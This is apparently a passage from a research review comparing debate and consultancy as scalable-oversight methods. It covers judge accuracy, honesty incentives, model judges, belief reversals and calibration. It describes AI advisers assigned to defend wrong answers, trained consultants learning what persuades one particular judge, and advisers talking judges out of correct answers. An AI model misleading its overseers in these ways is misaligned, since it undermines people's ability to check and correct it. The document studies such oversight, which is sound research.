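A common objection to these experiments is that a 50% honesty rate makes consultancy an artificially weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds that the consultant may have to defend an answer it would never have endorsed. The arithmetic supports the objection. If human consultants were honest 90% of the time, judges would slightly outperform the 84% accuracy they achieved in human debates, and they would reach 90% by always believing the consultant. Always believing the consultant would match debate at an honesty rate of 84%, so adding an opponent of the kind in this experiment may not improve the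 judge's overall accuracy when an adviser is wrong less than about one time in six.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because judges who knew that their adviser was usually honest would probably trust it more, which would raise both *T* and *D*. If their trust didn't increase, a more honest adviser could make them less accurate. This would have happened to the judges in the GPT-4 row, who were better at catching lies than at accepting the truth. Judges might also do better in a debate if they knew that one of the debaters was usually right.

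Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case, and they acknowledge that a model trained with human feedback may be right more than half the time. But the supervisor can't rely on that if it's unclear whether she can check the model. The honesty rate may also fall during training. If judges often follow incorrect advice, training on their approval rewards incorrect advice, as Wen and colleagues found with their evaluators.

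Which honesty rate to use depends on what we want to estimate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. We need the model's actual honesty rate to estimate how often such people get the right answer, and 50% could be far too low. We need *D* to estimate how well they would notice if the model misled them. Overall accuracy can be high even when *D* is very poor. The judge in the last row is right 90% of the time with a mostly honest adviser, yet she never catches an error.

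The formula also helps explain why more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. If a consultant argues for each answer equally often, its win rate is *w* = (*T* + *D*)/2. Accuracy is then ½ + *T* − *w*, and since *T* can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − *w*. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the model judge that Khan and colleagues used agreed with their strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so its accuracy with them couldn't exceed 60%. Debates have no such ceiling, because one of the two debaters always loses. Part of the contrast between the two trends therefore follows from how the measures are defined. The judge's tendency to agree with almost any consultant was still a real weakness, which the adversarial format protected against.

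### Advisers who choose their side

Researchers can also let the adviser choose which answer to argue for instead of setting an honesty rate. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the adviser chose the correct answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether or not it had chosen the correct answer. *T* and *D* in the formula were therefore about the same, and the judge passed on the consultant's mistakes along with its correct answers. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it prefers and an opponent defends the other. Judges did somewhat worse than in open consultancy when the preferred answer was right, and much better when it was wrong. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy. On the other tasks,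 the strongest judge of debates did about equally well in both formats, while weaker judges did better in open consultancy.

A judge can get more right answers from a mostly reliable adviser who has no opponent, but an opponent helps her notice when the adviser is wrong. Kenton and colleagues care more about the second benefit, because a judge who approves a model's errors during training will reinforce them. Their comparison is limited because they reused sessions with assigned sides, keeping only those in which the assigned side matched the answer the model gave when asked directly.

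Their results also show why we can't assume that *T* and *D* from a 50% experiment hold for a more honest adviser. Judges were worse at catching consultants who defended their own mistaken answers than at catching consultants assigned a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average for the judge too. Sincerity may also matter, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they argue for what they already believe. That study used subjective questions, so it couldn't measure accuracy. If the same is true of factual questions, assigning models to defend answers they reject will make wrong answers look easier to catch than they are.

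### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing these formats. They imagine a format called OpenTrust, in which the adviser picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on some school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would be over 90% accurate on those problems without providing any oversight.

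Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much an adviser gains by telling the truth. Suppose an adviser argues for the correct answer and the judge ends with a credence of *p*₁ in it. In a separate session, the adviser argues for the wrong answer and the judge ends with a credence of *p*₂ in that answer. The agent score difference is log *p*₁ − log *p*₂, which is 0.29 for credences of 0.8 and 0.6, using natural logarithms. Under OpenTrust both credences are 1, so the difference is zero and the adviser has no reason to be honest.

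Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers were wrong to compare debate with consultancy on accuracy, because accuracy reflects an adviser's incentive to be honest in debate but not in consultancy. That is true of their logarithmic measure of the incentive, but with a simpler measure, accuracy can reflect the incentive in both. Suppose an adviser earns one point whenever the judge picks its answer. A consultant expects *T* points when honest and *D* when dishonest, and if consultants are honest half the time, *T* − *D* equals twice the judge's accuracy minus 1. In a debate with accuracy *a*, the honest debater expects *a* points and the dishonest one 1 − *a*, so the difference is the same function of accuracy. By this measure, the incentive to be honest was 0.68 points in Michael and colleagues' human debates and 0.48 in the consultancies.

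When the adviser is honest 50% of the time, the judge's accuracy depends only on how much more often the judge accepts honest advice than dishonest advice. At any other rate, accuracy also depends on the adviser's own reliability. This is a better reason to use the 50% rate than the claim that it is a worst case.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, as the judge. Some of the advisers had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate gave the strongest incentive for honesty. Consultancy did worse than both a format in which the judge read one argument and asked nothing and one that rewarded advisers for agreeing with the judge's unaided answer. The researchers think that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. Results from one small model are weak evidence for that, and the human judges in the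 story experiments sometimes exposed a dishonest consultant through careful questioning. The method also assumes that a model told to defend a wrong answer behaves like one that has learned to deceive.

### Whether rebuttal matters

In a debate, unlike in a consultancy, the judge hears a case for both answers, and each debater can respond to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates* separates the effects of these two differences with two new versions of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers combine the two assessments. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote.

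| Format | What it adds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both sides, assessed separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides, read together | 75% |
| Debate | A chance to respond | 77% |

Seven of the nine points that separate debate from single consultancy come from hearing both sides, and only two from letting the debaters respond to each other. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal, as after two-turn debates. Refutation contributed little in this experiment, although Irving and colleagues had expected it to be the main reason that debate works. The debaters were small models with eight billion parameters, so they may have been bad at refutation.

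The experiment mainly tested the effects of training models to win. The researchers had the debater argue against copies of itself and rewarded arguments that raised the judge's confidence in the side it was defending. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. Although they didn't use the correct answers to train the debaters, the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points over the course of training (p < 10⁻⁶). This gain is small and was measured on only one kind of question. By contrast, training consultants to persuade the same judge had no clear effect on accuracy.

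Debaters and consultants also developed different habits during training. By the end, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. GPT-4o, brought in as a new judge, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had, with a correlation of 0.98 between win rates under the two judges. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on the original judge.

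### Code and logic puzzles in 2026

In 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested debate on programming tasks and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles. Two copies of a model each wrote a solution, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether each solution was correct. Both, one or neither could be correct. In some sessions the two copies debated. In others, each defended its own solution without seeing the other's defence, or the judge saw only the solutions.

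Judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally accurate in 4 and more accurate in 1. In nearly every condition, they did at least as well when they saw the solutions without any arguments. Judges did better with either format than when they solved the problem alone, but Elasky and Nakasako attribute all of that improvement to seeing a strong model's answer. Any comparison between debate and an unaided judge may therefore partly measure the effect of seeing an answer. This matters less in the story experiments, because the judge sees the same two answers in every format.

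The worst failures came when both solutions were wrong. On the programming tasks with GPT-5 models, judges were right in 11% of these cases after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. Judges who watched two models argue seem to have concluded that at least one must be right. That assumption is safe in most debate experiments, because the researchers assign the correct answer to one side, but no one can guarantee it outside an experiment. The judge of the Harrow bridge debate, for example, has to choose between the gravel and the deck, and nobody tests what she would do if a barge had hit the bridge.

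The 11% figure covers a minority of cases, since both GPT-5 solutions were correct in 82% of the programming rounds. The judges were also very small models. On the logic puzzles, debate improved when the stronger model wrote four versions of each speech and submitted the best. In one format, accuracy with GPT-5 models rose from 72.6% to 80.1%, above the 75.0% for consultancy.

Faulty answer keys also had a large effect on judge accuracy. Elasky and Nakasako found that 171 of the 1,140 original programming tasks had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Repairing these tasks raised judge accuracy by 20 to 25 points, more than twice debate's advantage over consultancy in either human experiment.

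A second study, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, was more favourable. In the debate, one model proposed a solution and a copy of that model acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. In the consultancy, the proposer defended its solution with no critic. The study reports macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

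| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The first three differences are statistically significant. These pairs, unlike the others, met both of two conditions: the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

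One programming task asked for a tree (a branching network of points) in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The proposed program rejected only totals smaller than the number of points, *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tested the examples it had been given and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried a tree with three points and a total of 3. The program should have rejected this request because the minimum for three points is 5, so the judge changed its verdict.

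In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection on the false grounds that the code handled zero as a special case. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict as judge, it had checked the solution 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% under debate. For the three pairs that benefited, the rate under debate was between 91% and 100%.

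Rebuttals again made little difference. When judges in the three successful pairs saw only the solution and the critic's first message, they reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A single independent criticism may therefore provide most of the benefit with fewer messages.

Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. When they simplified the judge's instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank but remained significant. The original instructions had encouraged scepticism and lowered the consultancy score by making judges reject too many correct solutions. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Qwen3-4B was a judge in both and benefited little in either, while the judges that did benefit were much more capable. The critic in the second study could also agree with the proposer, so its disagreement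 gave the judge some information.

### Model judges as stand-ins for people

Most of these results come from AI judges. They are direct evidence about training one model under another's supervision, but they are less reliable for predicting how people would judge, and the error can go in either direction.

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and a model judge was 22 points more accurate. The model was less accurate than people in both formats, especially in consultancy, where it tended to accept whatever the consultant told it. Using only the model judge would have made the benefit of debate look more than twice as large as it was for people. In other experiments, a model judge might miss a benefit that people would get. Kenton and colleagues suspect that current training prepares models to answer questions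 directly but gives them little practice at weighing opposing arguments.

Whether debate helps can also depend on which developer's model is the judge. In one setting, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). If they had tested only one of these judges, they could have reported either a success or a probable failure, depending on which one they used.

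Khan and colleagues found that their model judges preferred longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in both verdicts. To reduce these effects, the researchers limited the length of arguments and had every debate judged in both orders. Human judges who read a debate showed little preference for either answer position.

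Researchers have tried to make model judges more like people by training them on human verdicts. Before this training, the GPT-4-Turbo judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates* agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. After it, the judge was more accurate and better calibrated. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on human debates. It became more accurate when trained to give only the correct answer, and less accurate when trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning.

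## Measuring change in judges who begin with an opinion

Judges in the hidden-story experiments mostly began with no opinion, but people who judge claims about vaccines or nuclear fusion often already lean one way. An adviser can correct such a judge or talk her out of a right answer, and her final accuracy doesn't show which happened.

### Four transitions

A judge who answers before and after an interaction can stay right, stay wrong, move from wrong to right (a beneficial reversal) or move from right to wrong (a harmful reversal). The gain in accuracy is the share of beneficial reversals minus the share of harmful ones.

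Suppose 100 people judge the Harrow bridge question, and 60 are right before a debate and 65 afterwards. The debate may have corrected five people and misled nobody, or it may have corrected 30 of the 40 who were wrong and misled 25 of the 60 who were right. Accuracy rises by five percentage points in both cases, so the gain alone doesn't show how many judges the debate misled. In the second case, harmful reversals occurred in 25% of all judges and 42% of those who were right before the debate, so a reader needs to know which percentage a study reports.

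Rahman and colleagues also use a measure that covers judges who keep their answers, the truth-aligned confidence shift, which they describe as a change in confidence weighted by correctness. This amounts to counting a confidence rating as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong, then subtracting the first signed rating from the last. A judge who moves from a wrong answer with confidence 60 to a right answer with confidence 40 gains 100 points, and one who stays right while her confidence rises from 60 to 80 gains 20.

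If a rating of 0 means a guess and 100 means certainty, the judge's credence in the correct answer changes by half of this shift. The first judge's credence rises from 20% to 70% and the second's from 80% to 90%. If the rating is itself a probability, the shift can be negative even when credence in the correct answer rises. A judge who moves from "right, 20" to "wrong, 20" loses 40 points, although her credence in the correct answer has risen from 20% to 80%.

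Like the linear scoring rule, the shift rewards exaggeration. If 63% of judges are right and every judge becomes 10 points more confident in the same answer, the average shift is +2.6 points, even though nobody has learned anything.

### What can look like a gain

When luck contributes to an extreme result, the next result tends to be less extreme, which is called regression to the mean. Suppose 100 judges who know nothing about a question guess between two answers, read something useless and guess again. About 50 will be wrong at first, and about 25 of those will be right the second time. A researcher who looked only at the judges who began wrong would report that their accuracy rose from 0% to 50%. But the judges who began right would have fallen from 100% to 50%, and counting changes in both directions would show that overall accuracy stayed the same. A whole group's accuracy can also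 regress upward if bad luck made its first score low.

Comparing two groups helps only if they start from similar positions. Random assignment makes them equal on average, but small groups can still differ by several points. Comparing final accuracy then favours the group that started higher, while comparing gains tends to favour the group that started lower, which has more room to improve and may also rise through regression to the mean.

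The gain in accuracy from a debate can depend heavily on how accurate the judges were beforehand. If a debate corrects a third of wrong answers and changes no right ones, it adds 20 points to the accuracy of a group that starts at 40% and about 3 points to that of a group that starts at 90%. Comparing the share of initially wrong answers that each group corrects avoids this ceiling effect, although the more accurate group's few errors may be on harder questions.

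Treating repeated sessions by the same judge as independent makes results look more certain than they are. If each judge completes *m* sessions, and outcomes within a judge have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for independent sessions. With 8.8 sessions per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.78, so 448 sessions give about as much information as 252 independent ones. Judges may also improve with practice, or learn a fact in one session that helps them in another.

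### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 candidates and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges considered claims from a set of 121 about the disease, with GPT-4o as the debater or consultant. After removing low-quality work, the researchers had 448 debates and 448 consultancies. They also tried climate claims, with AI models as judges.

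The table gives reversals as shares of all sessions. Numbers that the researchers don't state directly can be calculated from the published accuracy figures and shares of changed answers.

| Judges and format | Right before | Right after | Beneficial reversals | Harmful reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| All, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 17.6% | 19.0% |
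| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |

Judges corrected wrong answers about equally often in debate and consultancy. Debate did better because judges who were already right kept their answers more often. Among mainstream judges who began with the right answer, 13% abandoned it after a debate and 36% after a consultancy. The pattern held at every level of initial confidence. Even judges who had rated their confidence at 70 or more gave up 27% of their right answers after consultancy, compared with 13% after debate.

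Of the 85 harmful reversals in consultancy, 71 happened when the consultant argued for a wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one. When the consultant contradicted them, judges switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong, although Rahman and colleagues write that such disagreement often provoked resistance. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer abandoned it in 61% of sessions where the consultant argued for a wrong one, compared with 39% for sceptical judges. These reversals account for much of the fall in mainstream judges' accuracy.

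The truth-aligned confidence shift followed the same pattern. For mainstream judges, it was +15.3 after debate and −12.6 after consultancy. For sceptical judges, it was +14.6 after debate and +6.9 after consultancy, though the +6.9 was not statistically significant.

Unequal starting points can't explain much of the 10-point difference in final accuracy. The debate sessions began 1.8 points ahead, so comparing gains reduces the difference to about 8 points. A larger concern is that each person judged many sessions, on average 8.8 debates or 6.6 consultancies. If the outcomes of one judge's sessions had a correlation of 0.1, a 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference would run from about 2 to 18 points, still favoring debate. The averages also imply that about 68 people judged consultancies and about 51 judged debates, so the two formats did not have exactly the same judges.

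It is less clear that debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptical ones. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical judges, but the difference between those advantages was not significant (p = 0.13) in a model that allowed for repeated sessions by the same person. The 4.7-point advantage is not clearly different from zero either. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.2 for it, while one caption gives p < 0.01, which is implausible for a difference that small between groups of 216 and 221 sessions.

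The judges' general views had little to do with how often they began with the right answer. Sceptics were correct about 61% of the time at the start and mainstream judges about 64%. Believing that masks work, for example, doesn't settle whether homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks, which was one of the claims. The judges had strong opinions about the pandemic, but those opinions didn't make either group consistently wrong about the claims.

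### Judges of unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues asked about general opinions that were more closely connected to the specific answers. For example, they first asked whether people had ever developed aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. Someone who answers no is more likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s only explored supersonic travel, when in fact it restricted an existing market. They call judges "grounded" if their general belief is true and "erroneous" if it is false. Judges' specific answers matched their general beliefs about 67% of the time.

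The 507 people in the paper's five experiments each judged a single debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier sessions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the question it had addressed (p = .028, adjusted for the number of tests). Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, accuracy did not change significantly (51.25% before, 48.75% after).

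Debate produced 19 beneficial reversals and 4 harmful ones, while consultancy produced 16 beneficial reversals and 18 harmful ones. As in the COVID-19 experiment, similar numbers of judges went from wrong to right in both formats, and the larger difference was in how many went from right to wrong.

#### Whether debate beat consultancy

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't. They ran a separate before-and-after test for each format, but a significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. A direct comparison has to account for the debate group starting 10 points lower. The table shows three such comparisons, with rough 95% intervals calculated from the published counts.

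| What is compared | Debate | Consultancy | Difference in points | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 57.6% | 48.8% | 9 | −6 to 24 |
| Change in accuracy | +16.3 | −2.5 | 19 | 2 to 36 |
| Final accuracy if half of each group had started right | 62.3% | 48.6% | 14 | 0 to 27 |

The last row applies each format's observed reversal rates to groups with the same starting accuracy. This seems the fairest of the three comparisons. It favours debate, but only barely excludes the possibility that the formats were equally good. With about 90 people in each group, the experiment was too small to measure the difference precisely.

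Regression to the mean may have contributed to the debate group's gain. Judges' initial accuracy was between 50% and 52% in the other four experiments, so the debate group's 41.3% looks unlucky. But regression can't easily explain why most of the people who changed their answers switched to the right one. If all 23 had guessed again, we would expect about 13 or 14 to switch to the right answer and 9 or 10 to the wrong one, but the actual numbers were 19 and 4.

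The consultancy group also had a larger share of grounded judges (60%, compared with 51% in the debate group), which explains about 2 of the 10 points between the groups' starting scores. Most of the remaining difference came from the erroneous judges, who began with 20% accuracy in the debate group and 37.5% in the consultancy group. The researchers recruited about 690 people and excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. If a belief group was too large, they removed some of its members at random.

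Debate judges were also paid more, an average of £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48 for consultancy judges, and may have read more carefully as a result. They only had to read, while consultancy judges also had to question the adviser.

#### Who gained most

Erroneous judges gained 24 points from debate and grounded judges gained 9. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that erroneous judges had more room to improve, and based on the percentages they report, this seems to explain nearly all of the difference. Among judges who began with a wrong specific answer, debate corrected 13 of 36 erroneous judges (36%) and 6 of 18 grounded judges (33%). Erroneous judges were still right only 44% of the time after the debate, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

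The outcome was different for one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4. After debate, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the researchers had given it true general beliefs, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when they had given it false ones.

#### Related questions

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Someone who had read a debate about 1970s supersonic policy might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed her view of supersonic aircraft in general, she should also do better on the new question.

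In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges' accuracy was 50.6% on the original question beforehand and 58.4% on a new question afterwards. Because the questions differ, the two figures don't measure a change in the same answer. Carro and colleagues instead tested whether the final accuracy was above chance and found no significant difference (interval 49% to 67%).

They nevertheless suggest that the benefit of debate carries over, because final accuracy was almost the same as in the group that answered the question under debate. But the interval for the difference between those groups ran from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so a modest benefit could have carried over completely or not at all.

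#### Votes

After the experiments, Carro and colleagues also sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's majority vote as its answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Both gains were significant (p = .028) and larger than the gains for individuals.

Some of this follows from how majority voting works. If three judges each have an independent chance *p* of being right, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This is lower than *p* when *p* is below one half and higher when *p* is above it, so voting enlarges a rise that crosses 50%. Individual judges in these groups improved by 13 points. If their accuracy rose from 45% to 58%, for example, the formula predicts that the majority's accuracy would rise from about 43% to 62%, which almost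 exactly matches the observed result.

Voting could still be useful, since 62% is better than 58%. But the larger gain doesn't mean debate had more effect on people in groups, who never spoke to each other. Weighting by confidence produced only two more correct groups than majority voting, both before and after the debate, so the experiment provides little evidence about which method is better.

When people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, the discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

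### When the AI supplies the opinion

The judges in these experiments formed their opinions before any AI spoke to them. But a supervisor checking an AI system's work will often see its answer first, or be able to guess it. If she knows that the system is usually right, she may adopt its answer and then look for evidence that supports it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with advisers that gave their own answers and were right 75% of the time.

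In the first study, 192 people answered one question each on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They stated a probability before and after questioning an AI model as much as they liked. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before talking to the model.

Final accuracy was 71%, lower than the 75% people would have scored by copying the answer the model gave when asked directly. People partly resisted its errors. The average shift would have taken someone from 50% confidence in the model's answer to 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. But on the 192 questions the model got wrong, people ended up with the right answer only 72 times. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer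 by questioning it in different ways, or both. Catching contradictions may not work with a model that is consistently wrong or lies competently.

Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly change the overall gain in accuracy. It did make people more accurate when the model was wrong (p < .001), although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Kenton and colleagues found the same with model judges when the adviser chose its own side.

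The second study gave people more time and better evidence. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers stated a probability before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. The researchers had told them that the AI was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research, but it didn't improve their accuracy (73% with the list, 74% without).

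Reading the answer raised people's confidence in it, which is reasonable when the adviser is usually right. Online research then raised their confidence further, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened with the later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. A judge who finds informative evidence and weighs it properly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers.

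Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became surer of the AI's conclusion whenever they confirmed any of its claims, including true claims that didn't support the conclusion. That is plausible, but ordinary web searches may also mislead laypeople on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to see whether people who had never read the AI's answer tended to make the same mistakes. Ten people researched the questions without AI help and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them outscored all 106 people in the main study and two did worse than almost all of them, so researchers would need a much larger group to estimate the effect of seeing the AI's answer first.

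## Whether judges' confidence matches their accuracy

The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in the wrong answers as well as the right ones. This is a problem for a supervisor who wants to act on confident verdicts and check the rest, because that approach only works if judges are right more often when they are more confident. To read their confidence as a probability, the supervisor also needs judges to be well calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right.

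### Calibration plots and expected calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers sort judges' answers into bins by stated confidence and calculate the share of correct answers in each bin. A calibration plot has one point per bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If a judge is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

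The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the plot as a single number, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. The table describes an invented judge who answered 100 questions like the one about the Harrow bridge.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points underconfident |
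| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 15 points overconfident |

Her ECE is 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.065, or 6.5 points. Her average confidence is 76.5%, only 2.5 points above her overall accuracy of 74%, because her underconfidence at 60% partly cancels her overconfidence at 95%. The ECE is larger because it adds the sizes of both errors.

### Calibrated but useless

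A judge can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero without being able to tell which answer is correct. Suppose answer A is correct on half of the questions, and a judge always gives it a 50% probability. Her probabilities are calibrated, but they don't help anyone choose between the answers.

The Brier score doesn't have this weakness, and splitting it into parts shows why. In a bin where the judge's confidence is *c* and her accuracy is *a*, her average penalty is

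*a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*² = (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

The last term equals ¼ − (*a* − ½)². Averaging over all her answers therefore gives

Brier score = average of (*c* − *a*)² − average of (*a* − ½)² + ¼.

The first average is her calibration error, which resembles the ECE but squares the gaps. The second is her resolution, which grows as her accuracy in each bin moves away from the 50% she would get by guessing. The final ¼ is the base uncertainty, the score of someone who knows only that the two answers are equally likely. (If A is correct on a share *b* of the questions instead of half, the base uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*). Researchers then have to bin her credences in A and measure resolution from *b*.)

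| Judge | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the first table | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.195 |
| Right 74% of the time, always says 74% | 0 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.192 |
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

The judge in the first table has the worst ECE of the three, yet she is far more useful than the judge who always says 50% and scores only slightly worse than the one who always says 74%. Almost all of her resolution comes from being right 74% of the time. Varying her confidence across questions adds only 0.005, because her answers at 95% were no more accurate than those at 80%. This small gain is less than the 0.008 she loses to calibration error, but a supervisor deciding which verdicts to double-check depends on it, and the judge who always says 74% doesn't provide it.

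### Bins and small samples

The ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins. Merging bins can lower the ECE but never raise it, because overconfidence in one bin can offset underconfidence in another once the two are combined. If researchers put all of the invented judge's answers into one bin, her ECE falls from 0.065 to 0.025.

Narrow bins create the opposite problem. They hold fewer answers, which makes judges look worse calibrated than they are. A perfectly calibrated judge who gives ten answers at 80% confidence will often get seven or nine right. Since the ECE ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Her average gap is 9.7 points with ten answers in the bin and about 3 points with 100. With a single answer, the gap is 20 points if she is right and 80 if she is wrong, an average of 32. An experiment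 with fewer sessions will therefore tend to have a higher ECE even if its judges are just as well calibrated.

Researchers can estimate how much sampling noise inflates expected calibration error (ECE) by simulating perfectly calibrated judges who give the same confidence reports, then calculating their ECE. The Brier score doesn't use bins and doesn't have this bias, but its calibration and resolution components are biased when researchers estimate them from binned answers.

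### Confidence in the hidden-story debates

Michael and colleagues calculated the ECE of their judges' final verdicts using bins ten points wide. The ECE was 0.11 in human debates, 0.16 in GPT-4 debates, and 0.17 in both kinds of consultancy. Judges of human debates were therefore the best calibrated, but their confidence still differed from their accuracy by 11 points on average.

Part of each ECE is probably sampling noise. Perfectly calibrated judges who spread their answers evenly over the five bins from 50% to 100% would still have had an ECE of about 0.06 by chance in the 154 human debates, and 0.07 to 0.08 in the other settings, which had 76 to 96 sessions each. We can't subtract these amounts from the measured ECEs, because the bias shrinks when real miscalibration is large. But the difference in sample size may explain 0.01 to 0.02 of the advantage for human debate.

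The rest of the advantage is also uncertain. Accuracy alone has a standard error of about 3 points in the human debates and 4.5 in the human consultancies, so a 6-point difference in ECE between them could easily be due to chance.

Judges were most clearly overconfident at the top of the scale. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time, only 4 percentage points above their overall accuracy. Under the log score, a judge who says 99% and is right 88% of the time averages −0.81, but she would average −0.53 if she said 88%.

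Flaws in the answer key may account for some of this overconfidence. Because of them, even a perfect judge would have reached only about 92.5% accuracy. A judge who was 97% sure of every correct reading would therefore have looked 4 or 5 points overconfident. But judges knew they had to predict the official answer, so they could have allowed for bad questions.

Judges are overconfident when they report high confidence, which weakens one of the hopes for debate. Michael and colleagues expect some questions to produce arguments too complicated for the judge to follow, and they hope the judge would then be unsure instead of confidently wrong. That requires good calibration at high confidence, where their judges did worst.

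#### Credences from every round

The calibration plots use more data than the final ECEs. To get enough credences in each bin, Michael and colleagues included the unscored ones from earlier rounds. On these plots, judges in all four settings were overconfident between 90% and 100%. Below 90%, they were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

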